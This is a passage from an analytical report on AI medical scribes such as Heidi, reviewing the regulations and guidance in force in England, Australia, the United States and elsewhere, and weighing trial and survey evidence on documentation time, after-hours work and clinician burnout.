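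NHS England followed this with a warning on 9 June 2025. Its chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, wrote that tools that didn't meet NHS standards put patients' safety and data at risk. The hospital trust, the GP practice or "individual clinicians" would be liable for using one, according to an extract in Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025). Any scribe that summarised consultations also needed at least Class 1 medical device status, the lowest-risk category.

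Small practices had trouble complying. The Surrey and Sussex LMCs, local committees that represent GPs, thought it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own clinical safety officer. Practitioner-level training cost £475 and places were limited. The committees recommended getting help from integrated care boards, the local NHS bodies that plan services, but many boards couldn't yet provide it consistently. Essex LMC was still reminding practices of the same obligations the following January, in *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026).

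Other clinicians didn't know the rules existed. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS's digital blind spot*, argued that the June letter showed that many clinicians didn't know their legal duties when using digital tools. They based this on their own clinical and commercial work, not a survey, but their claim is consistent with the high share of "don't know" answers when surveys ask about workplace policies.

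Most of the growth in Heidi's use by GPs probably came after the first guidance. The surveys by Blease and colleagues imply that about 5% of all UK GPs had used Heidi by January 2025 and 24% by January 2026. On these figures, about four in five of the GPs using Heidi had started within the past year. Some of them must have started before late April, and the first survey may have missed some users. (The surveys also covered the whole UK, while NHS England's guidance applies only to England.)

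By the time of Heidi's survey in May 2026, NHS England had added three more things. The first was a register of suppliers, which opened on 16 January. HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026) names Heidi as one of the original 19, and by October NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30. The suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that they have submitted the required evidence, endorses none of them, and leaves the choice of supplier to each hospital or practice.

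The second, also in January, was a revised version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. It limited pilots to four months, which makes the Walsall practice's two-year pilot look odd, though "pilot" may be a loose term for a tool the practice had already approved. It also required scribes to connect to the patient record, partly to stop staff pasting notes into the wrong patient's file. Copying and pasting is how a doctor can use a free scribe without her IT department. NHS England said the guidance wasn't meant for people using unauthorised applications outside their workplace's supervision.

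The third addition, in March, did include instructions for individual clinicians. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires staff to check that their organisation has approved the product, tell patients about it at the start of the appointment and check every note. They don't need explicit consent, but they must respect a refusal. If the organisation has no policy on scribes, staff should talk to its IT, clinical safety or information governance team. So in May 2026, an English nurse who knew about this national guidance could follow it even if her hospital had no policy.

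NHS England had published national guidance on AI scribes more than 15 months before Robinson, in an article on Heidi's NHS survey, referred to the "lack of NHS-wide AI policy", though the description may be fair for chatbots. It was also pushing hospitals to adopt scribes. According to NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, the national planning framework directs NHS organisations to deploy them "at pace". The lead hospital trust in the Midlands dates this expectation to April 2026.

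### The Midlands contract

The Dudley Group NHS Foundation Trust's *NHS launches largest ever procurement of AI clinical documentation* reports that Heidi won a competition to become the only supplier on a Midlands purchasing framework for 15 hospital and community trusts and 1,239 GP practices. A practice can buy Heidi through the framework without running its own procurement.

The widely quoted figure of 70,000 clinicians is the number the framework covers, not the number using Heidi. It is unclear whether the figure includes GPs. The Dudley Group gives it as the total for trusts and practices together, whereas NHS England counts "over 70,000" in the trusts and the practices in addition.

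Three trusts, in Dudley, Walsall and Wolverhampton, went live in May 2026, the month of Heidi's survey. NHS England announced the framework on 15 July, within a day of the survey's release. Will Goodwin, who directs digital transformation in the region, said NHS England had done the "heavy lifting centrally on governance and compliance" so that practices wouldn't have to repeat it. In the Midlands, at least, employers were providing both a recommended tool and much of the paperwork for it. If any clinicians there took part in the survey, few could have benefited by then.

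### When a scribe becomes a medical device

A scribe that takes notes can escape medical device law, while one that helps with diagnosis can't. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published its rules for telling them apart on 29 July 2026, and Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) uses very similar ones. In MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), the technology inside the product doesn't settle the matter. A supplier, or a hospital checking one, can work through it in five steps:

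1. Read what the manufacturer claims in its instructions, website and adverts. If it promises that the scribe "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", the scribe is a device, even if all it does is write summaries.
2. Look at what each feature does. Transcribing, summarising, filling in templates and drafting letters are administrative. So is suggesting a billing or diagnosis code for a condition that someone named aloud. Suggesting a diagnosis or treatment of the software's own is medical.
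3. Disregard general disclaimers such as "this product is not for diagnosis". They don't cancel out a diagnostic feature.
4. If the scribe is a device, find its risk class. In Britain, software that provides a diagnosis, or decisive information for one, is in Class IIa and needs certification from an outside body. Class I devices don't.
5. Start again whenever an update adds a feature.

Suppose a woman tells her GP that she has had a cough for ten days. The GP listens to her chest, says it sounds like bronchitis and asks her to come back in a week if it hasn't cleared. An AI scribe that drafts a note of this and suggests the code for bronchitis isn't a medical device, because everything it wrote came from the conversation and the GP checks it. A scribe that also adds "Consider pneumonia. Suggest chest X-ray" is a device, because neither the GP nor the patient mentioned pneumonia or an X-ray.

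If the software went on to order the X-ray without asking the GP, it would even more clearly be a medical device. The MHRA gives a similar example of an agent that decides which tests a patient needs and orders them. Heidi began selling agents in October, and whether any of them is a device depends on what it does and whether a clinician has to confirm it. Heidi's chief medical officer, Simon Kos, had predicted in January that regulators would probably treat scribes as devices once they took on diagnostic or treatment functions, and told The Medical Post that the company welcomed this.

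The Australian rules differ in some details. In one of the TGA's examples, a scribe that drafts a referral letter stays outside device law only if it doesn't decide what is relevant in the patient's record. A tool that picks the three most important conditions out of twenty years of notes would have trouble meeting that condition. Australia also lets suppliers leave some software that supports clinicians' decisions off its register of approved devices. To qualify, a scribe must show how it reached its recommendation, leave the judgement to the clinician and not analyse data from another medical device. The supplier must also notify the TGA.

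The July guidance relaxed the rules for British scribes that only summarise. NHS England had demanded Class 1 medical device status for them since June 2025, and in January 2026 it still considered AI summaries likely to make a product a device. The official position in England was therefore stricter when clinicians answered Heidi's survey than it was ten weeks later. NHS England and the MHRA told hospital boards in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that some scribes that just transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes aren't devices. Boards must still ensure that staff are trained and review the output, that someone is accountable for decisions based on it, and that the contract lets the hospital check performance when the supplier changes its AI model.

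BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the change dismayed doctors and patient advocates because it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. The Royal College of Physicians also objects, in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, that two similar products could face different rules because their makers describe them differently.

The college is right that ambitious marketing can turn a note-taker into a device, since the MHRA's own examples include two scribes with identical functions, only one of which is a device. But modest marketing doesn't excuse a scribe that suggests diagnoses. Plain summaries are the more serious problem. If a draft leaves out that a patient's chest pain spreads to her left arm, the next doctor to read it may not think of her heart. The MHRA classes software that writes these summaries as administrative because a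 clinician reviews the draft, so catching such omissions depends heavily on how well clinicians do that.

### Australia

The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) published professional guidance on AI for clinicians on 22 August 2024, 21 months before Heidi's survey. Ahpra regulates doctors, nurses, pharmacists, psychologists and other health professionals, working with a national board for each profession. The Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia's *Applying your code of conduct to evolving technologies* (2024) announced the guidance to nurses and midwives the same day.

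Ahpra's *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* explains how clinicians' existing duties apply to AI, without adding new ones. Clinicians who use a scribe are responsible for checking its notes. They need to understand its intended use and limits, and where it stores patients' data. They must get informed consent, a stricter rule than England's, and Ahpra warns that recording a consultation without consent may be a crime. They should be aware of their employer's arrangements for overseeing AI. An Australian doctor who told Heidi that she had no formal guidance may have had none from her employer, but she did have guidance from her regulator.

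The timing only partly fits Heidi's account. Scribe use in the newsGP polls rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025. Some GPs had clearly started before Ahpra published anything, but if the two polls are comparable, close to half of the later users started when Ahpra's guidance was already available. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI clinical use guide* (2025) has offered more detailed help since August 2025, with steps to take before, during and after using an AI tool. The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners also has guidance on scribes.

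Oversight of the products was weaker. Ahpra wrote in 2024 that scribes usually aren't medical devices. But the TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called for a review of scribes after users reported that the tools frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments the clinician hadn't mentioned. In a briefing for a parliamentary hearing in February 2026, government officials wrote that many AI products, including scribes, fell outside the device framework and "have little oversight" (Attwooll, 2026, *‘Little oversight’: Officials air AI scribe worries*). They also worried that some suppliers might not know their cloud services sent patients' data abroad.

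This is good evidence for a version of Heidi's claim, though one that is unflattering to scribe companies. Australian law already covered scribes that suggested diagnoses, but it wasn't being enforced. An earlier version of the TGA's position, reported in GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care*, was that any scribe generating a diagnosis the clinician hadn't stated was a medical device and had to be on the official register before anyone supplied it.

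The TGA began by asking suppliers to provide information voluntarily. *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (Harradine, 2026), a presentation by a TGA official, reports that the agency was still reviewing their answers in July 2026. At a conference in early August, Tracey Duffy, the head of the TGA's product quality division, announced that the review had "moved into compliance action" against suppliers of unapproved devices. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that she had found "scope creep" and poor monitoring but didn't plan any new legislation because she considered the existing rules flexible enough.

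*AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the review examined 12 scribes and found that eight had functions that made them medical devices. None of the suppliers had registered their software as a device. The TGA had told newsGP that it was prioritising the most widely used products but wouldn't comment on individual ones, so we can't assume that Heidi's was among the eight. A clinician could have followed all her employer's instructions and still used one of the eight scribes, which the suppliers shouldn't have been selling.

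The survey's release coincided with the creation of a national Office of AI on 15 July 2026. Yass Omar, Heidi's head of legal affairs, told Mitchell that the office could bring more consistent guidance on privacy and clinical safety to healthcare. The work announced in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* is rather different and includes a national AI standard, energy and water requirements for large data centres, and copyright protection. The office may turn to healthcare later, but it didn't exist when the respondents were surveyed and had announced no rules on scribes.

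### The United States, Canada and elsewhere

In the United States, the main privacy law is much older than AI scribes. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and the federal privacy rule that followed require a hospital or practice to have a contract with any company that handles identifiable patient information on its behalf. A doctor who records patients with a free app can put her practice in breach of this rule if the vendor hasn't signed such a contract, even if nobody at work has mentioned AI.

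American device law makes roughly the same distinction as the British and Australian rules. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded administrative software from the definition of a medical device. It also excluded some software that makes recommendations to clinicians, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. A scribe that only drafts notes therefore doesn't normally need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration.

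Guidance for hospitals came much later than these laws. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary recommendations on using AI. The recommendations are that hospitals have a policy and people responsible for it, tell patients about AI where appropriate, train staff and monitor the tools after buying them. Heidi's order of events is correct here. In the American Medical Association's surveys, 38% of doctors were already using AI in 2023, well before the Joint Commission published this advice.

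Some states have added narrower rules. Since January 2025, California has required clinics and doctors' offices to label AI-written messages to patients about their health, unless a licensed clinician has reviewed them. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 requires therapists to get a client's written consent before using AI to help with a session that they record or transcribe.

Canada's most visible official measures are the national, Ontario and British Columbian lists of vendors, all in place by January 2026. The lists help clinicians and health authorities choose a product, but they don't replace a workplace policy on when to use it or how to check the notes. The paediatric rheumatologist Tommy Gerschman told The Medical Post that he had started trying scribes "out of curiosity" around mid-2023. He was an early user, and if the British Columbian list appeared after that, it can't have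 influenced his decision.

New Zealand's health service went further than most by assessing particular products. Its expert group on AI endorsed Heidi and gave three other scribes conditional endorsement, according to a conference presentation by Prictor. A New Zealand hospital doctor who used Heidi after this might still have had no written policy from her department, but she would not have been ahead of the authorities.

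Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has required organisations that use AI, including hospitals that use AI scribes, to make sure their staff understand it well enough. The Act's much heavier requirements for high-risk systems hadn't taken effect by May 2026. They would mainly apply to scribes that count as medical devices and need an outside assessment, so a simple note-taker would probably not be covered.

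### What was in force in May 2026

Heidi's respondents in all these places were subject to privacy law, and many also had national or professional guidance covering AI. The table leaves out the MHRA's guidance, the Australian Office of AI and the TGA's move to enforcement, all of which came after the survey.

| Place | Law that applied to scribes | National or professional guidance on AI | Workplace policy |
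|---|---|---|---|
| England | Data protection law, patient confidentiality, and device law for products with a medical purpose | NHS England guidance (April 2025, revised January 2026), warning (June 2025), supplier register (January 2026) and advice for staff (March 2026) | Up to each trust or practice; staff without one should ask |
| Australia | Privacy Act, state laws on recording, and device law for scribes that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Ahpra guidance (August 2024), national safety commission's guide (August 2025) and GP college guidance | Up to each employer; clinicians should know what it is |
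| United States | HIPAA, federal device law and some state laws, including those in California and Illinois | Joint Commission recommendations (September 2025), voluntary | Recommended for hospitals |
| Canada | Federal and provincial privacy laws | Vendor lists, national and provincial (by January 2026) | Up to each employer |
| New Zealand | Privacy law | Health service's endorsement of Heidi, date unclear | Up to each employer |
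| European Union | Data protection law, device law and the AI Act's staff training duty (February 2025) | Varies by country | Up to each employer, which must ensure staff understand the AI they use |

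## Whether AI scribes reduce paperwork and burnout

Clinicians have to check every note that an AI scribe drafts, so a scribe saves time only if checking a note is quicker than writing one. On average it is slightly quicker, and in the better studies clinicians with a scribe spend roughly 8 to 24 fewer minutes on notes in a full clinic day. The evidence that they work less in the evening is weak. Burnout scores improve more than one would expect from such small time savings.

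### How researchers measure each outcome

Researchers usually measure time spent on notes with the electronic health record's logs, which show how long a clinician has a note open. Logs don't depend on anyone's memory, but they miss work that clinicians do outside the record. In Sanmark (2026), *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, Swedish clinicians who edited a draft inside the scribe spent a median of 93 seconds on it. The health record's logs would include none of that time, so they may overstate the savings of a GP who corrects her draft in Heidi and pastes the finished text into the record.

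The same logs show how much clinicians work after hours, meaning the time they spend in the health record outside scheduled clinics or on days with no clinics. They spend much of that time on test results and patients' messages, which a scribe that only writes notes doesn't handle.

The shortest burnout questionnaire has one question with five possible answers. Researchers conventionally count anyone who picks the third ("I am beginning to burn out") or worse as burnt out. Longer questionnaires average the answers to several questions.

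Paperwork and burnout can change independently. A GP who finishes her notes 20 minutes sooner may spend that time answering messages and still go home at her usual time. A colleague might spend as long on notes as before but feel better, because correcting a draft is less tiring than writing one after his twentieth patient.

### Minutes spent on notes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), funded mostly by UCLA and the US National Institutes of Health. For two months, 238 doctors in 14 specialties were assigned to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a scribe called Nabla, or continue their usual practice. Compared with the usual-practice group, Nabla users cut their time per note by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX users cut theirs by 1.7%, which could easily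 be chance.

The time savings are small. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users spent an average of 41 seconds less on each note than before. But doctors without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster per note, so only about 23 seconds of the improvement can be attributed to Nabla. Over a day of 20 visits, that is just under eight minutes.

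This is partly because doctors didn't use the scribes in most visits. Nabla users turned theirs on in 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds per visit, so a doctor who used Nabla every time would save 26 minutes in a day of 20 visits. That estimate is probably too high, since doctors presumably chose the visits where they expected a scribe to help most.

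Clinicians used the scribe much more heavily in the University of Wisconsin's trial, reported in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to receive a scribe made by Abridge in one of three waves, six weeks apart. Those still waiting served as the comparison group. After the researchers removed a few implausible values, they found that the scribe cut time in notes by 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes, per eight-hour day (15 to 26 minutes). The university's hospital system and the National Institutes of Health funded the trial, with no contribution from Abridge.

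The largest study is not randomised. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, of whom 1,809 got access to a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. Adopters' documentation time fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours for every eight hours of scheduled patient care, while other clinicians' rose from 2.55 to 2.66 over the same period, a difference of about 13 minutes between the two changes. After adjustment for visit numbers, calendar month and lasting differences between clinicians, the difference was 16.0 minutes (13.7 to 18.3), a reduction of about 10%.

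Total time in the health record fell by 13.4 minutes, less than the time saved on notes, so some of the saved time probably went to other work in the record. Before adoption, adopters spent 7.36 hours in the record for every eight hours of scheduled care, but only 36% of that was documentation, so even a scribe whose notes needed no checking would leave nearly two thirds of the time unaffected.

Time savings also varied widely around the average. Primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes on documentation, while surgical specialists saved 7.0. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes, but only 32% of adopters used it that often.

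NEJM Clinician correctly restated the main result as about two fewer minutes in the record per hour of clinical care. *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time* (Shroff, 2026) reported it as 16 minutes saved per visit. At 20 visits a day, that would be more than five hours saved, about twice as long as these clinicians originally spent on documentation.

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), a study from Singapore, avoided the problems with logs by using direct observation. Five trained observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians, with and without a scribe the hospital had built. Documentation took 15% less time with the scribe (4.5 minutes per consultation instead of 5.3). The total time per patient didn't change significantly, but clinicians spent more of the consultation looking at the patient (77.1%,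 up from 69.6%).

Scribes reduced documentation time far more in simulations than in ordinary practice in the UCLA trial. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care clinicians seeing simulated patients spent 69.1% less time on documentation with a scribe, though the encounters didn't get significantly shorter. Simulation results show roughly what a scribe can do when clinicians use it every time.

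A scribe may also shift paperwork from the person who writes the note to the people who read it. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study from the autumn of 2026 in which scribes modestly reduced median documentation time but produced longer notes. To use invented numbers, if a scribe saves the writer one minute but the extra text takes each later reader 20 seconds, the hospital has lost time overall by the fourth reader. Notes don't always get longer, though. In *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging*, a small randomised trial of DAX, the median note got 35% shorter, although with so few clinicians that could have been chance.

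Human scribes can save doctors more time than AI scribes do. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites a programme in two American emergency departments where human scribes cut doctors' documentation time by 36%. But human scribes are expensive. After the Wisconsin trial, the number of practitioners there who used remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which saved US$4.4 million. An AI scribe can therefore be worth buying for a hospital even if it saves doctors less time than a human scribe would.

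### Work after hours

The evidence for scribes is least convincing on whether they reduce the time clinicians spend catching up on notes at home in the evening, which is central to Heidi's case. Rotenstein and colleagues found that adopters spent 3.1 fewer minutes in patient records outside working hours per eight scheduled hours, with a confidence interval from 6.8 fewer to 0.5 more. The reduction was statistically significant in some of their alternative analyses, as well as among women (6.2 minutes) and among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (19.7 minutes). Fully qualified doctors showed essentially no change.

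The Wisconsin result depends on how one treats extreme values. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) gives an average of 30 fewer minutes of work outside work. Afshar and Baumann attributed the top 3% of observations partly to the way they had converted the logs to a standard day. When they excluded those observations, the effect shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant, so the smaller figure is safer to quote.

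Results from two other programmes look better. Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, reports that after-hours work in the record fell by up to 16.6% at Jefferson, an American hospital group. "Up to" suggests that this was the best of several results, not the average. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a voluntary programme in 14 primary care practices where after-hours work was 32.1% higher ten days after clinicians started, then 41.7% below its original level by day 50. If that pattern is common, a two-week evaluation could make it look as if scribes increase after-hours work. The day-50 result could just as easily overstate the benefit for other clinicians, because the participants were volunteers.

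Evenings may not improve much, partly because a scribe saves time in small pieces. Saving a minute after each of 20 visits helps when a clinic is running late, but it doesn't necessarily let anyone leave earlier. Adopters in the five-site study also had an extra half a visit a week, which would use up some of the time saved.

### Burnout scores

The evidence on burnout is more encouraging, although all of it is self-reported by clinicians. In the Wisconsin trial, the scribe reduced a combined score for exhaustion and detachment by about 20%. The share of practitioners with high work exhaustion also fell, from 56.1% to 35.4%. Those percentages match 37 of 66 people and 23 of 65, so they probably compare the start of the trial with its end, and something other than the scribe could explain part of the drop. The 20% reduction is more reliable because it comes from the randomised comparison.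 Professional fulfilment, the trial's other main outcome, rose only slightly, and Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the rise wasn't statistically significant.

The effects at UCLA were smaller. According to *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an earlier version of the paper, exhaustion fell by 0.27 points (0.07 to 0.48) on a scale from 0 to 4 among doctors with either scribe. A broader score for burnout and working conditions improved by 2.76 points on a scale from 10 to 50. These were secondary outcomes, and Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm them.

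In the UCLA trial, DAX users' burnout scores improved as much as Nabla users' did, even though DAX saved no measurable time. Exhaustion fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla. If scribes relieved burnout mainly by saving time, Nabla users' scores should have improved more.

One of two plausible explanations is that a scribe makes the work easier without making it shorter. Doctors with either scribe rated their task load lower, and the Singaporean clinicians could look at their patients more. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest something similar, that clinicians may value moving time from documentation to other work even if the total hardly changes.

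The other explanation is that doctors felt better because they got something they wanted. Doctors know whether they have a scribe, and those who volunteered for one but didn't get it may have been a little disappointed. A trial could test this by giving the comparison group a different new tool, so that both groups had something to look forward to. Both explanations are probably partly true. The 20% reduction at Wisconsin lasted throughout the trial, which is longer than one would expect from novelty alone, but the trial ran for only 24 weeks.

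The best-known burnout result comes from *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025), a study with no comparison group. The researchers surveyed clinicians at six American health systems before they got Abridge's scribe and again after 30 days. The share who were burnt out fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, a drop of 13.1 percentage points (6.5 to 19.7). The clinicians also reported spending 0.9 fewer hours a week on notes outside clinic, or 10.8 fewer minutes per working day.

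*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, covered 13 studies of scribes. It pooled results and calculated prediction intervals, which estimate the range of results to expect in a new setting. The intervals for burnout included the possibility of no effect, so a hospital that buys a scribe can reasonably hope for less burnout but can't count on it. The review also rated the evidence on documentation time as low certainty and noted that most of the research concerns two products, Abridge and DAX.

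### Why studies of volunteers look better

A before-and-after study gives the scribe credit for everything that changed in the meantime. At UCLA, it would have credited Nabla with the whole 41 seconds per note instead of 23. Rotenstein and colleagues' data contain a bigger example. Adopters' total time in the record fell by about 35 minutes per eight scheduled hours between the earlier and later periods. But other clinicians' time fell as well, and adopters were also seeing fewer patients. Only 13.4 minutes remained after the comparison and adjustments. (The 35 minutes is a rough guide, because the later period began when the first clinician at each hospital group got a scribe, so it includes some months before other adopters had theirs.)

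People also tend to sign up for help when they are struggling. Of the 181 clinicians eligible for the primary care programme described in I.M. Matters, 66 enrolled, and they had more patients on their lists than those who didn't (an average of 691, against 544). Someone who volunteers after an unusually bad month will probably have a better one next, even without a scribe.

In the study by Olson and colleagues, only 272 of the 451 volunteers completed both surveys. If burnout didn't change among the rest, the average fall would be about eight points instead of 13. Response rates were much lower in a study at Mass General Brigham and Emory Healthcare. Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note taking technology* (2025) reports that 22% of the users at Mass General Brigham and 11% of the 557 at Emory answered the final survey. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of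 Documentation Burden and Burnout* found that the share of Emory clinicians who said documentation had a positive effect on their well-being rose from 1.6% to 32.3%, but the final figure represents only about 20 of about 61 respondents.

Small pilots have the same problem. The systematic review *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* lists one study in which 83 clinicians completed the survey but only 19 provided data on documentation time.

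The way researchers ask can also push answers up. In the study by Olson and colleagues, Abridge sent the surveys for five of the six health systems, and the answers weren't anonymous. The questions in the second survey began with "With Abridge", which pointed clinicians to Abridge as the cause of any improvement. Olson and colleagues discuss most of these weaknesses, and the two who analysed the data had taken no money from the company.

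Uncontrolled studies often find bigger time savings than controlled ones. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, a before-and-after pilot, found that time in notes fell by 20.4% and after-hours work by 30.0%. Still, one clinician in the pilot found the scribe "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

Randomised trials also have limits, some of which can understate the benefit of scribes. The UCLA trial counted every doctor assigned to a scribe, including those who barely used it, so its estimate suits a hospital deciding whether to buy one but is too low for a doctor who would use it all day. Trials also recruit volunteers, who may not be typical even when they are randomly assigned to groups. UCLA found its doctors through emails and recommendations from their managers, and Wisconsin accepted only people willing to use the software. Trials don't always find smaller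 effects than other studies, either. The raw fall in high exhaustion at Wisconsin, 21 points, was larger than the fall in burnout that Olson and colleagues found, although the two questionnaires aren't directly comparable.

### A study at one of Heidi's customers

None of the studies above tested Heidi. The closest to an independent evaluation comes from Beth Israel Lahey Health, a Boston-area hospital group. Europa Press' *La IA ahorra tiempo a los médicos al redactar informes* (2026) reports that researchers there analysed more than 1.6 million visits to 902 doctors between July 2024 and January 2026. After enrolling in an AI scribe programme, doctors spent 1.2 fewer minutes per visit with notes open in the health record. Frequent users saved 2.5 minutes, while the time hardly changed for those who rarely or never used the scribe, which suggests the saving wasn't just a general trend. After-hours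 documentation, same-day note completion and productivity didn't improve.

Europa Press doesn't name the scribe or say who paid for the research. But *What 103 physicians really think about AI in medicine* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that the group rolled out Heidi, citing Nancy Cibotti, who oversaw the rollout and then became Heidi's chief medical information officer in the United States. The study therefore probably covers Heidi, at least in part, although the group could have used other scribes during those 19 months. The researchers work for Heidi's customer, so they are more independent than Heidi itself but not wholly disinterested.

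Cibotti said the rollout saved an average of 3.8 minutes per visit, about three times the published figure. She was speaking in April 2026 at a webinar that Heidi sponsored, where she also questioned whether the hospitals in the five-site study had used the right tool in the right way. Medical Economics doesn't report how the 3.8 minutes were measured. The figure could come from clinicians' own estimates, or from the most enthusiastic early users. Unless Heidi explains it, the figure from 1.6 million visits deserves much more weight. If the published study is of Heidi, the product performs about as well as its competitors.

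A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and saves 1.2 minutes per visit saves 24 minutes a day. Frequent users would save 50 minutes, enough to make a noticeable difference to their day. But many of these doctors don't see patients all week. The study covered 1.6 million visits by 902 doctors over 19 months, or about 22 visits a week each, so the typical doctor may have saved closer to 26 minutes a week.

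| Source | How the time was measured | Saving on notes | In a full clinic day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | Logs, randomised | 23 seconds per note | 8 minutes |
| Tan and Heng | Observers with and without a scribe | 0.8 minutes per visit | 16 minutes |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Logs, compared with non-adopters | 16 minutes per 8 scheduled hours | 16 minutes |
| Afshar and Baumann | Logs, randomised | 0.34 hours per day | 20 minutes |
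| Europa Press | Logs, before and after enrolment | 1.2 minutes per visit | 24 minutes |
| Sanmark | Clinicians' recollection | 2.0 minutes per note | 39 minutes |
| Medical Economics, quoting Cibotti | Not stated | 3.8 minutes per visit | 76 minutes |

The last column assumes 20 visits a day where the saving is per visit or per note.

### What clinicians say about the time they save

Clinicians tend to estimate larger time savings than studies measure. The Swedish clinicians in Sanmark's study estimated that a typical note had taken 6.69 minutes without the scribe and now took 4.72 minutes with it, a saving of 29%. They gave both figures in one survey, after at least three months and 100 notes with the scribe, so the survey excluded anyone who had tried it and given up. Some of Sanmark's co-authors work for Tandem, which makes the scribe, though the statistician doesn't.

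In the Philips survey, 46% of clinicians reported savings that add up to at least 132 hours a year, which Philips calculated by multiplying a median saving of three hours a week by 44 working weeks. At the rate Rotenstein and colleagues measured, a clinician with 32 scheduled hours a week would save about an hour a week on documentation. The figures don't strictly conflict, because Philips asked about every kind of AI tool, and software that reads scans or finds old test results could save time that a scribe can't.

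The gap between survey answers and health records is wider for patient numbers. Half of the clinicians in the Philips survey said AI had increased their capacity to see patients, and those seeing more reported a median increase of eight a week. The health records in the five-site study show an increase of half a visit a week.

Philips also found that 47% were doing less overtime or taking less work home, and that 49% felt less stressed. Nurses are the best judges of whether they feel stressed, but these answers are poor evidence that AI caused the changes. Another 23% said other demands quickly absorbed the time they saved, which fits the logs better.

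In a Heidi-sponsored poll of 103 doctors, which Medical Economics published in May 2026, 42% had saved no time on a typical clinic day and 20% had saved more than an hour. The 42% figure may make scribes look less useful than they are, because the details suggest that it includes non-users. The article describes this group as doctors who use the tools, but it doesn't say how many doctors answered the question.

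Only 70% of the doctors were using or evaluating a scribe, which leaves about 31 who were doing neither. If all 103 doctors answered the question about time saved, about 43 said zero, almost certainly including the 31 with no scribe. That would leave 12 of the remaining 72, or 17%, and some of those 12 may have been comparing vendors and not yet had a scribe. The share of actual users who save no time could therefore be as high as 42% or well below 17%, so the poll doesn't show that scribes fail to help two in five users.

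### Whether scribes keep clinicians in work

Heidi's boldest claim about benefits is that AI helps 73% of clinicians sustain a longer, more manageable career. A survey of working clinicians is badly suited to testing this because it leaves out everyone who has already quit, and because respondents have to imagine what they would have done without AI.

Cibotti says that when Beth Israel Lahey Health was about to introduce new health record software, some clinicians told her they would retire early to avoid it. She persuaded them to try Heidi as well, and none of them retired. Her account may be accurate, but it doesn't establish that Heidi was why they stayed. People often threaten to leave over new software and then stay, and there was no comparison group of similarly reluctant clinicians without a scribe.

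Afshar and Baumann heard something similar in Wisconsin when they interviewed ten participants after the trial. Nearly all said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if the hospital took the scribe away. Disappointment is much milder than resigning, though, and the ten used the scribe for most or nearly all of their patients.

A good study of retention would use employer records to track when clinicians resigned, retired or cut their hours. It would compare clinicians who had a scribe with similar clinicians who didn't, for at least a year and preferably several. The order in which clinicians get the scribe should be random, as it was in Wisconsin, because a doctor who plans to retire soon is unlikely to bother learning new software. Without randomisation, scribe users would appear to stay longer even if the scribe had no effect.

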